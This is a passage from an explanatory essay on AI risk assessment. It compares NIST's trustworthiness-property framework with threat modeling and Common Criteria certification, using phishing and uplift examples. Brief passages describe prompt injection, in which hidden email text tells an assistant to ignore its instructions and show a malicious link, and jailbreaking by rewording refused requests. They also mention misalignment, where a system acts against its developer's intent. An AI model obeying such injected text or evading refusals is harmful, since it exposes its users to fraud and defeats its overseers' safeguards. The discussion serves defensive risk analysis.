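# Threat modeling and trustworthiness properties: two ways to assess AI systems and how they have been combined

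## Two ways to assess an AI system

People assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two main ways. In property-based assessment, they judge a system against a list of qualities it should have, called trustworthiness properties, such as reliability, fairness, transparency or security. In adversary-centric assessment, they judge the system by what it lets particular attackers achieve. Companies, standards bodies and lawmakers use both methods, sometimes on the same system, and the results can differ greatly.

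Suppose a user asks a chat model, an AI system that writes text in reply to typed requests, for a polite, urgent business email asking the recipient to log in and approve an invoice by five o'clock. The model writes a good one. The user then adds a link to a fake login page and sends the email to two hundred employees of a company he has never worked for. The email is now a phishing message, one that tricks people into revealing passwords or other sensitive data.

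*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, discusses phishing. In their own small tests, language models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. Their main observation is that the email itself is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all, so they want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model.

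### Questions about the model, questions about the user

An assessor with a property list would examine the model. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains one such list. Applying it to the invoice email, the assessor would check whether the model follows the request without inventing facts (validity and reliability), writes as well for a user called Adebayo as for one called Smith (fairness), keeps other people's personal details out of the text (privacy), and resists tampering by outsiders (security). A good model passes all of these checks. The list also includes safety, which the assessor cannot judge from the email because an honest office worker might have asked for exactly the same text.

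An assessor with a threat model would start from the user. A threat model is a stated account of who might cause harm, what they want, what they have, and the steps they would take. A person or group that might deliberately cause harm is called a threat actor, and the assessor describes them by their goals, skills and resources. The assessor would ask whether the user is a lone fraudster with poor English or a gang that already employs fluent writers, and how they got two hundred addresses. The assessor would also ask whether the user can build the fake page, get past the company's mail filter, and use a stolen password before somebody changes it. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) lists such questions for language models, covering what behaviour the attackers want from the model, what motivates them, how many there are, how much computing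 power they have, and whether they can query the model repeatedly to find a weak spot.

Some threat models are mathematically exact. A common one in research on image classifiers lets the attacker add any change δ to an image as long as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, meaning that the size of the change, on a chosen measure, is at most a small fixed limit ε. The researcher also states whether the attacker can see the classifier's internal parameters or only its outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers had still not solved even this problem after more than a decade, and that it is unrealistic because a real attacker has no reason to stay within ε. The account of the phisher is far less exact but much more realistic.

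The two vocabularies overlap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that over 100 experts helped to produce, defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Under that definition, safety, a trustworthiness property, already includes harm caused by attackers. But nobody can estimate how likely that harm is without specifying the attacker, and a list of properties does not do that.

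### Attack, misuse and failure

The phisher's email is a case of misuse, the deliberate use of a working system to cause harm. The model worked as its makers built it to, and the victims may never have used the model themselves.

In an attack on the system, by contrast, somebody makes the system itself go wrong. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that also involves email. The paper comes from Microsoft's AI red team, which tests products by imitating attackers. Suppose an AI assistant summarises a worker's inbox. A scammer sends the worker a message containing hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and display a malicious link. Language models often fail to separate instructions from the material they are processing, so the assistant may show the worker the link. Security researchers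 call this prompt injection. Unlike in the phishing example, the user is innocent and the system has a weakness that an engineer could try to repair.

An AI system can fail without an attacker. Suppose an honest user asks a model to write an invoice email, the model gets one digit of the account number wrong, and a customer pays a stranger. The customer could lose as much as they would to a phisher. A threat model of fraudsters would not include this error, and NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning explicitly excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause problems without an adversary.

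Keeping these apart matters because a remedy for one often does nothing for another. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) borrows an illustration from network engineering. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number that she computes from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one to match her version. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key Eve does not have. One could add that neither method would help with phishing, where the message arrives exactly as its sender wrote it.

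*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference between accidents and attacks in terms of probability. Accident rates are fairly stable over time, so an engineer with enough data can estimate how often each kind of accident will happen. Attackers adapt, so a fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses may occur every time for an attacker who has learned how to trigger it. Good behavior in 999,999 out of a million ordinary conversations is therefore evidence that a model rarely fails by accident, but little evidence that it can withstand an attack. This is why security specialists tend to reason from the worst case.

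Some cases are both attacks and misuse. Suppose the phisher says openly that he is running a scam, the model refuses, and he rewords the request until it complies. This is a jailbreak. He has defeated a safeguard (a measure meant to prevent misuse, such as refusals, monitoring or limits on access) in order to misuse the model. People differ on how much jailbreaks matter. Qi and colleagues describe critics who dismiss them because the resulting bomb-making advice is too naive to work; a security specialist can reply that somebody broke a protection the system was meant to have, whether or not the advice works. People also use the word "misuse" differently. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev kept it for deliberately getting round technical restrictions that a system's owner has imposed. The polite invoice email would be misuse only in the broader sense, since the phisher never met a restriction.

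Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts harms by who, if anyone, intends them. In misuse, the user intends harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes occur when the system does not know that its output will cause harm, and structural risks occur when harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault. Misalignment can still have a threat model of a sort, which treats the AI system as an untrusted insider. Threat modeling is of little use for mistakes, for which the paper recommends ordinary safety engineering such as testing, or for structural risks, which often call for new norms or institutions.

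### Uplift and marginal risk

Suppose the assessor has settled on the lone fraudster with poor English and now needs to find out how much the model helps him. Marginal uplift is the increase in what an actor can do with a model, compared with what they could do without it, so it depends on both the model and the actor. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, Carter Musheno pictures a ladder leading up to a gate. Each actor arrives with part of the ladder already built out of money, expertise, materials or contacts, and AI may add some of the missing rungs. A gang fluent in English already has the rung that the fraudster lacks, so it gains less from the model's help with English.

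Marginal risk is the increase in expected harm to society from a model, compared with a stated baseline, the baseline being the situation without the model. Getting from uplift to marginal risk takes some arithmetic. In outline, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds risk from four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts by each × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

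An attempt has several steps, and its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps worked. The figures below are invented. Each successful attempt costs the victim $1,000, and the model helps with only one step, writing a convincing email.

| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance the email convinces, without → with the model | Chance the other steps succeed | Expected harm, without → with the model | Marginal risk |
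|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fraud by poor writers | 10,000 | 10% → 80% | 10% | $100,000 → $800,000 | $700,000 |
| Fraud that two people want to commit | 20 | 10% → 80% | 10% | $200 → $1,600 | $1,400 |
| Common fraud, strong mail filter | 10,000 | 10% → 80% | 0.01% | $100 → $800 | $700 |
| Mass fraud by fluent writers | 1,000,000 | 80% → 84% | 10% | $80 million → $84 million | $4 million |

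The uplift is equally large in the first three rows, where the fraudster becomes eight times as likely to produce a convincing email, but the marginal risk in those rows ranges from $700,000 down to $700 a year. It is small in the second row because hardly anybody wants the outcome, and in the third because a later step stops nearly everyone. The last row has a slight uplift but the largest marginal risk in the table, because so many people are already attempting the fraud. An evaluator who measured only how well the emails read would have ranked these cases in nearly the reverse order of their marginal risk.

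In the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call email scanners and lists of known bad addresses the best defences against phishing, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, makes the broader point in its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, that a model may help with only some of them, and that controls elsewhere in the chain may matter more.

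Rare attackers can still pose a large risk if each success does enough damage. If each success in the second row did a billion dollars of damage instead of a thousand, the same two people and the same twenty attempts would give a marginal risk of $1.4 billion a year. The fact that almost nobody would try is therefore decent reassurance about petty fraud but not about weapons.

The table also assumes that the model changes only the quality of the writing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes help that makes each attempt more likely to succeed, as better writing does, from help in launching more attacks and help in reaching richer or better-defended victims. If the model also let each fraudster in the first row send ten times as many emails, the marginal risk in that row would rise from $700,000 to $7.9 million.

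The figures in the table's last column depend on the baseline, which here is no AI at all. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as what a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Under that definition, every figure in the column would fall to zero if a rival's model already wrote equally good emails and fraudsters could use it as easily. Companies do not agree on which baseline to use.

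### Where the two methods come from

Property lists for AI came largely from ethics guidelines. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025) credits four documents with consolidating the idea of trustworthy AI: guidelines from a European Union expert group, principles from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), a recommendation from UNESCO, and NIST's risk framework. The European group's seven requirements include human oversight, non-discrimination, and the well-being of society and the environment, which go beyond the properties a factory inspector would check in a product.

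Other items on the lists are older and come from engineering. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions for which a system was designed, which applies equally to machines without AI. Qi and colleagues note that NIST's framework refers developers to transport and healthcare for lessons on safety, and to NIST's own cybersecurity framework for security.

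Threat modeling comes from computer security, where specialists consider an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants it, and a vulnerability through which the adversary might get it. Lin and colleagues apply this scheme to AI, where the assets include the model's parameters, its training data and the computers it runs on. In their account, as in ordinary computer security, the defender tries to preserve the properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Computer security has therefore long used properties and adversaries together, although mostly to protect systems from outsiders. Someone who uses an AI system for phishing, by contrast, is a customer, and the system is working properly.

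Qi and colleagues argue that AI risk management has to cover both accidents and adversaries, because a regulator who uses "safety" to mean only accidents may overlook attackers. This is a good argument for covering both, but it does not settle whether adversary models can be made part of trustworthy-AI risk management, in a single process that leads to one set of decisions. An organisation that tried to combine them would have to decide whether to treat the attacker as one more item on the list of trustworthiness properties, as a way of testing every property, or as the subject of a separate study. Somebody would then have to weigh a fairness score against an estimate of fraud losses. Standards bodies, companies and the European Union have made different choices, and NIST's 2023 framework starts from the properties.

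## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: assessment by properties

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI systems in any sector. NIST wrote it under a 2020 act of Congress. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The first part describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The second describes four functions, or groups of tasks, that an organisation uses to check for those characteristics and act on the results.

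### The seven characteristics

The table paraphrases NIST's definitions. The checks in the last column are illustrations.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A possible check on a general-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use, and goes on doing so without failure under given conditions | Compare its answers with known correct ones |
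| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Ask about drug doses and look for errors that could injure someone |
| Secure and resilient | It prevents unauthorised access and use, and withstands or recovers from attacks and other shocks | Hide hostile instructions in a document and ask for a summary |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results | See whether users know where to complain |
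| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means in context | Ask users whether they can tell why it gave a particular answer |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over facts about themselves | Try to extract personal details from its training data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It does not discriminate, and people with disabilities can use it | Compare the quality of its answers across dialects |

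NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics and considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest ones, so an assessor cannot simply add up seven scores. The characteristics can also conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate when data are scarce. Testing can measure the conflict, but someone still has to decide which characteristic matters more in that setting. NIST also leaves the choice of measurements and passing thresholds to human judgment.

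### The four functions

The framework's functions are govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome, such as having a documented risk tolerance. An organisation may pick the ones it needs.

A university might want to give its students and staff a general-purpose assistant built on a model it licenses from a developer. It would begin with the govern function. University leaders would take responsibility for the decision, name the people who will run each check, and decide how much risk to tolerate. They would also add the assistant to an inventory of AI systems, plan how to retire it, and write down what to do if the developer's model fails.

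In the map function, staff record what the assistant is for, who will use it, what it does not know and how people will oversee it. They then estimate the likelihood and size of each good or bad effect, drawing on expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. NIST also wants them to anticipate risks from unintended uses. By the end they should know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

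In the measure function, testers work through the characteristics, starting with the most significant risks. They might find that the assistant gets 4% of questions about exam rules wrong, and that it gives harsher feedback on essays by non-native speakers. They document whatever they cannot measure, and consult people who did not build the system. After launch, they keep monitoring the system, and users get a way to report problems and appeal outcomes.

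In the manage function, leaders rank the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, then mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. The university might block questions about exam rules, warn students about the essay feedback and accept the remaining risks. It also needs a way to switch the assistant off. NIST says that if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risk.

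This is a sensible way to find faults in an assistant, but it would catch a student who uses the assistant to send phishing emails only if someone at the university considered that misuse during the map function. None of the 72 subcategories calls for a description of an attacker. NIST's appendix on "AI actors" covers designers, developers, deployers, evaluators, end users, affected communities and the general public, but has no entry for people who mean harm. The evidence NIST suggests for estimating likelihood comes largely from ordinary use and past incidents, so it would reveal a common fraud sooner than a rare and serious attack.

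### How the Generative AI Profile classifies help with weapons

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the companion volume usually called the Generative AI Profile, does this for systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes twelve risks that such systems create or make worse, and assigns each risk to one or more of the seven characteristics. These are five of them:

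| Risk | Assigned characteristics |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Safe; explainable and interpretable |
| Confabulation (confident false statements) | Fair; safe; valid and reliable; explainable and interpretable |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Safe; secure and resilient |
| Information security | Privacy-enhanced; safe; secure and resilient; valid and reliable |
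| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Fair; safe; privacy-enhanced |

The assignments are not much help in planning tests. "Safe" applies to ten of the twelve risks, so it hardly distinguishes them. The information security entry covers both hackers who use a model and hackers who attack one, although the remedies differ. NIST gives no reason for linking weapons to explainability. An explanation of how a model produced a nerve gas recipe might interest an investigator, but it would be at least as useful to someone making the gas. A footnote suggests grouping the risks instead into malfunctions, misuse by humans and risks to society. Weapons would then fall under misuse, which seems more natural.

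The discussion of weapons is better than the labels because it outlines a threat model, with an actor, a baseline and a chain of steps. The actor is a person without formal scientific training, and the baseline is a search engine. NIST points out that making and using a chemical or biological agent still takes expertise, materials and infrastructure, and concludes that the effect of AI depends on which barriers hold attackers back and how far AI lowers them. It cites research in which language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine, but limits that finding to the models available at the time.

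Little of this reasoning carries over into the actions that NIST suggests. In one, NIST tells designers in a single sentence to use threat modeling to anticipate risks, without explaining how. More concrete actions include involving national security professionals, checking the training data for weapons information, and testing whether the system properly handles requests that could lead to cyberattacks or weapons. NIST also tells organisations to evaluate whether "the model may misuse" weapons information, an odd wording that implies no person is involved.

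The Profile is thin here partly because its working group concentrated on governance, the origin of digital content, pre-release testing and incident disclosure. NIST also limited the Profile to risks for which evidence already existed, whereas a threat model can include an attack that nobody has yet tried.

### Do the properties detect only failures?

Assessing reliability detects little other than failures, and a sceptic might say the same of the other properties. A poisoner might need five correct answers in a row from a chemistry assistant. If the assistant answers each question correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, his chance of getting all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the developer makes the assistant more reliable by raising its accuracy to 95%, his chance becomes 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which is roughly ten times as high.

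The developer could add a requirement that the assistant refuse to help poisoners. A correct answer to the poisoner would then count as a failure, because NIST defines reliability as performing "as required". But the developer would have to think of poisoners first, and the definition of reliability doesn't prompt them to.

The definition of "safe" is wider. A system is unsafe if, "under defined conditions", it leads to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment, even if it doesn't malfunction. An assistant that correctly explains how to make a poison could therefore be unsafe, depending on whether the defined conditions include a user who wants to poison someone. NIST leaves that open, so two universities could test the same assistant and reach opposite verdicts because only one of them had considered such a user.

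NIST treats safety more narrowly when it turns to measurement. Its subcategory on safety testing calls for metrics that reflect reliability, robustness, monitoring and "response times for AI system failures". NIST also advises being able to shut down systems that deviate from what people intended or expected. This advice does not clearly cover an assistant that gives accurate chemistry answers on request, because the assistant may be working as intended.

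"Secure and resilient" comes closest to covering misuse by name. According to NIST, resilience extends to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data". But resilience is the ability to keep functioning, or to return to normal, after something goes wrong, and the student who has the assistant write a phishing email does not disrupt its functioning. His access is also authorised, because the university gave him an account. The university could make his use formally unauthorised by forbidding fraud in the terms of use, but it would still need a way to detect it.

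Assessors who score this property may therefore consider attackers in detail and still miss misuse. *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems*, Ekeh's 2026 doctoral paper, scored eight systems based on language models, using their public documentation. Each met less than 40% of the security requirements at first, and at least 61% after Ekeh included additional security controls. But the assessment deals with threats to the system's own confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a system could meet every requirement and still write the phishing email.

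The definitions leave room for attackers, at least under "safe" and "secure and resilient". The larger gap is what an assessor would have to add to apply them to misuse, which includes an actor and a baseline. NIST does say that assessing a system meant to assist or replace people requires something to compare it with, and it recommends considering alternatives that do not use AI. But these comparisons are about how well the system does its intended job, while an assessor of misuse needs to know what an attacker could do without the system. The Profile goes further in its comparison with search engines and in a footnote where NIST observes that any notion of harm presumes a baseline that the harmful factor makes worse.

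The remaining part is the threshold. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, and tells organisations to define a reasonable one where no law or industry guideline does so. In the Profile, NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds for performance or assurance before release, including for risks involving weapons, but gives no figures. Leaving the threshold open is defensible in a guide meant for hospitals, banks and toy makers, which could hardly share one. It works less well for misuse, because NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, and the victims of phishing or poisoning are mostly outside the organisation. A university could therefore truthfully report that a phishing risk was within its tolerance even if people outside the university lost their savings.

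### The revision of the framework

NIST is revising the framework, but nothing it has announced would add the missing attacker, baseline or threshold. In August 2026, a notice at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), part of the online edition, said that a revised version was in progress. According to the notice, the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The clearest candidate for removal in the framework itself is the govern function's category on workforce diversity.

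At the end of September 2026 the framework still had its old name, although NIST had begun to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated that month, lists the framework alongside a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

NIST is writing about attackers in other documents. In November 2026, it released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, arranged partly by attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2026). The same month, it requested comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring uplift. Its draft guidance on misuse is also a separate publication. An organisation that wants a single process has to combine these documents with the framework.

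### Is safety a property of a model at all?

Adding an actor, a baseline and a threshold would make the tests more informative. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic doubt, which is whether any test of a model alone could show that it is safe from misuse. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on the context in which somebody uses it.
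2. A model can base its decision only on what it knows and what the user gives it.
3. An attacker can leave out the part of the context that would reveal the harm.
4. The model then cannot tell the attacker's request from an honest request in the same words.
5. It must therefore help both users or refuse both, and refusing both would often make it useless.
6. So, with a few exceptions, safety from misuse is not a property of the model.

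The invoice email, with its fake login page out of the model's sight, fits every step.

This argument applies less to NIST's framework than to a test of refusals, because NIST applies the characteristics to whole systems in their social setting, and its map function is meant to establish context. But university staff can describe only the context they know about. They can record that students will use the assistant to write emails, but that will not help them find the phisher's login page.

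By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, exceptions to the first step would be outputs that do harm in almost any context. Sexual images of children are the clearest example. NIST notes in the Profile that even images resembling no real child can divert time and resources from the search for real victims. A model can refuse to make such images without knowing anything about the user. Accidental harm is also largely outside the argument. Somebody who asks for a safe dose of a painkiller has no reason to hide why, so it makes sense to test the model's answer.

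The third step is more convincing for some uses than for others. A model that only drafts text has access to very little of a phishing campaign, while an AI agent that also builds the login page and sends two hundred emails has access to most of it and could reasonably be expected to detect it. A careful phisher would split the work among several accounts or write the page himself. Then only the provider could detect the pattern, by monitoring across accounts.

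A published reply to the essay argues that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that the model is sometimes a sensible place to intervene. Other interventions belong in the surrounding system or in the setting where people use it. According to the reply, choosing the best level takes skill, and blanket statements that rule one out do not help.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences outside the model, not all of them. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. The reply is right that a refusal that stops half of all careless fraudsters may well be worth having. That does not mean a test of the model can show that it is safe, because careful fraudsters will still get their emails.

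Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is harder to defend when the developer removes a dangerous ability in training, or never lets the model acquire it. If a developer leaves papers on making viruses more contagious out of the training data, and the model never learns the laboratory techniques in them, it cannot help a would-be bioterrorist with those techniques, however he words his request and whatever he conceals. The model still cannot distinguish him from an honest virologist, but the protection no longer depends on that. The fifth step also fails, because most users lose nothing when this help is withheld from everybody. With phishing they would lose a great deal, since the ability in question is writing emails. The argument's reach therefore depends on how many dangerous abilities are as widely useful as writing emails, and how many are as specialised as altering a virus.

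The absence of a dangerous ability is a property of the model, and a tester can check for it without knowing who the users will be. NIST does not include it among its seven characteristics, though it does suggest checking training data for weapons information. An assessor might even rate a model without such an ability as less valid if its intended users included virologists.

An attacker might get around the removal by pasting the missing papers into his request or, if the model is open-weight (anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters), by training the ability back in. The developer also has to choose what to remove. Deleting the one step that untrained people keep getting wrong might reduce the risk considerably more than removing instructions that appear on the first page of any web search, which would hardly reduce it. A test of the model can confirm that the step is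 gone, but the developer can't know it was the right one to delete without knowing who lacks it, what else they have, and where else they could learn it.

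## The Common Criteria: security certification that derives properties from attackers

Computer security specialists faced a similar problem long before AI developers did, because the features that make a firewall secure depend on who will attack it. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products (ISO/IEC 15408), is probably the oldest fully worked-out combination of the two methods. Under the standard, a vendor describes the attackers, then derives from them the properties its product must have. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of how these evaluations go wrong, reports that more than thirty countries recognise the certificates and that products for US national security systems need one.

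### The Orange Book graded features

The Orange Book, an earlier standard that the US Department of Defense published in 1983, instead sorted products into classes from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest, mainly by their security features and the evidence that those features worked. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) summarises the classes. A C2 product needed individual logins and a record of security-related events. A B1 product also had to label data by sensitivity and enforce rules based on the labels. The summary describes B2 products as "relatively resistant to penetration" and B3 products as "highly resistant", but doesn't specify which attackers they resist.

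The Orange Book's labels were meant to stop a specific attacker, an untrusted program that copies classified information to a place where people with lower clearance can read it. Most companies had other worries. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a history by one of the draft's reviewers, reports that by 1990 commercial customers clearly did not need the label-based controls and would not use them. Only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher by then. The National Research Council also complained that vendors got no credit for security beyond the listed requirements. A fixed list of features suits buyers who are worried about the attacker it was designed to stop. The Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart around the end of the 1990s, let vendors and buyers specify their own attackers and security features.

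### From a threat to a required function

A vendor's claims go into a document called a security target. As an invented example, take a company that sells terminals on which university lecturers store exam papers. Under the Common Criteria (2022), a threat consists of an agent, a harmful action and an asset. The vendor can describe the agent further by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. It also lists policies, which are security rules that the buyer or the law imposes, and assumptions about the place where people will use the product. A security target for the terminal might contain these entries:

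| Part of the security target | Entry for the exam terminal |
|---|---|
| Threat | A student (agent) guesses a lecturer's pass number and copies (harmful action) an exam paper (asset) |
| Policy | The university must be able to find out who opened each paper |
| Assumption | Staff are present whenever the terminal room is open |
| Objectives for the product | Let only authorised lecturers open papers; record who opens them |
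| Objective for the surroundings | The university keeps the room staffed |
| Required functions | Check pass numbers; lock the terminal after repeated failures; keep a log |
| Justification | The lock makes guessing slow, which counters the student; the log enforces the policy |

The justification has to work in both directions. Every threat needs at least one objective that counters it, and every objective for the product needs at least one function that achieves it. In turn, every function must serve an objective, and every objective must address a threat, a policy or an assumption, so the vendor cannot pad the document with irrelevant functions. The terminal has a lock because somebody might guess pass numbers. If the only threat were a thief stealing the terminal and removing its disk, the lock would do little, and the vendor would need to encrypt the disk instead.

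Evaluators accept the vendor's assumptions as true without testing them, though they can object to unrealistic ones. The vendor may therefore make assumptions only about the product's surroundings, not about how the product behaves.

The standard takes the list of threats as given and does not explain how to find them, though it states that the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on the list's quality. A vendor can draw up the list with a separate method such as STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of threat types. The standard also counts accidents as possible threat agents, so the same document can cover a power cut and a dishonest student. The next step, scoring attacks, is harder to apply to accidents because the score depends partly on the attacker's skill.

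### Scoring an attack

The threat in the table does not specify how capable the student is. Evaluators measure this with attack potential, the effort that an attacker needs to exploit a weakness. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) has a table of points for five factors, which evaluators add up. Here are the points for three versions of the guessing attack:

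| Factor | Possible points | Four digits, unattended room | Six digits, unattended room | Six digits, staffed room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (needs access for a month or more) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
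| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **7** | **17** |

The four-digit version follows an example in the methodology. Pass numbers may not repeat a digit or form a run such as 4567. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers without a repeated digit, and excluding the 14 runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after six failures, but the count resets after five minutes, so a patient attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. Finding the number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours, which scores 1 point because it is more than a day but less than a week.

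The six-digit versions are invented variations. Six digits allow 151,190 possible numbers, and the average attack takes about 52 days, which scores 7. If staff watch the room, 52 days of access is hard to get, which adds another 10 to the score.

The total shows what kind of attacker could succeed:

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential needed |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic |
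| 14–19 | Moderate |
| 20–24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond High |

The vendor states in advance which attackers the product withstands, and the product fails if evaluators find a successful attack that needs no more attack potential than those attackers have. In an unattended room, the terminal fails at every level. (The methodology rates a total of 1 as below Basic, although its own table starts Basic at 0, but the terminal fails either way.) In a staffed room, the six-digit terminal can pass evaluation against Enhanced-Basic attackers, but not against Moderate ones. Buyers can also use the table to decide which level to ask for. A university that wants to stop even the 17-point attack has to ask for a product that withstands at least Moderate attackers.

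Ten of the 17 points come from the staff in the room, and the evaluators only assumed the staff would be there. If the university leaves the room unattended during the holidays, the score drops to 7, but the certificate stays the same.

The scores are also fairly rough. According to the methodology, the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. They measure how hard an attack is, not how likely it is. Motivation is not scored separately, because it is difficult to derive a probability of attack from it. In the risk formula for phishing, a score gives some idea of the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not of how many people will try or how much damage each success will do.

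### Secure against whom?

The six-digit terminal in a staffed room is secure against a student with a free afternoon, but not against one who can visit undetected for two months. "The terminal is secure" is therefore neither true nor false until somebody specifies the attacker. Common Criteria results include that specification. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that issues certificates, explains that an evaluation at the second-lowest level gives assurance against attackers with Basic potential and does not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more.

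Cryptographers define security in terms of an attacker. In one common form, an encryption scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker limited to t steps of computation has a probability above ½ + ε of telling which of two messages was encrypted. The definition also specifies what the attacker can do, such as only read encrypted messages or also have messages of his choice encrypted. Whether a scheme counts as secure can depend on these details. For example, a one-time pad combines a message with a random secret key that is as long as the message and never reused. It hides the message even from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. But an attacker who can alter the encrypted message, and who knows the amount in a payment order and where it appears, can change $100 to $900 without learning the key.

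Research on robust machine learning uses the same kind of definition. A classifier f is robust on an image x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change and ε is the limit on that size. The measure and the limit define which changes the attacker can make. A classifier might withstand every attack that changes each pixel by at most 1% and still fail when someone puts a bright sticker on the object, which changes a few pixels a lot.

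Requiring security against everybody would avoid the need to name an attacker, but almost nothing would pass. For example, a student who bribes a lecturer gets the exam paper no matter how long the pass number is.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics have long complained that evaluations are slow and expensive. According to Patel, they take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate covers one exact version in one configuration, so an operator can keep running the certified version only by leaving known flaws unpatched. National bodies can extend a certificate to minor updates, but attackers move faster than this process. In the textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson (2020) calls the world of such schemes "moribund" and argues that assurance now depends largely on how long and how diligently the vendor will keep patching.

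Another complaint is that evaluators examine documents more than products. GCN (2007), a US trade publication on government technology, reported that security specialists considered the process a "paperwork drill". Lipner recalls that vendors in the Orange Book era wrote design documents to satisfy evaluators, not to guide their own engineers, and that early Common Criteria evaluations were similar. By his account, when outside researchers began finding flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, it became evident that evaluated products held up no better than others. Researchers have also found flaws in products certified to resist strong attackers. Patel cites ROCA, a flaw in how some chips certified at high assurance levels generated cryptographic keys.

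The most serious criticism is that the vendor has too much control over the evaluation. It writes the security target, and it chooses and pays the laboratory. It can exclude difficult components from the evaluation, or declare that another system will handle logins, so that evaluators assume this function works instead of testing it.

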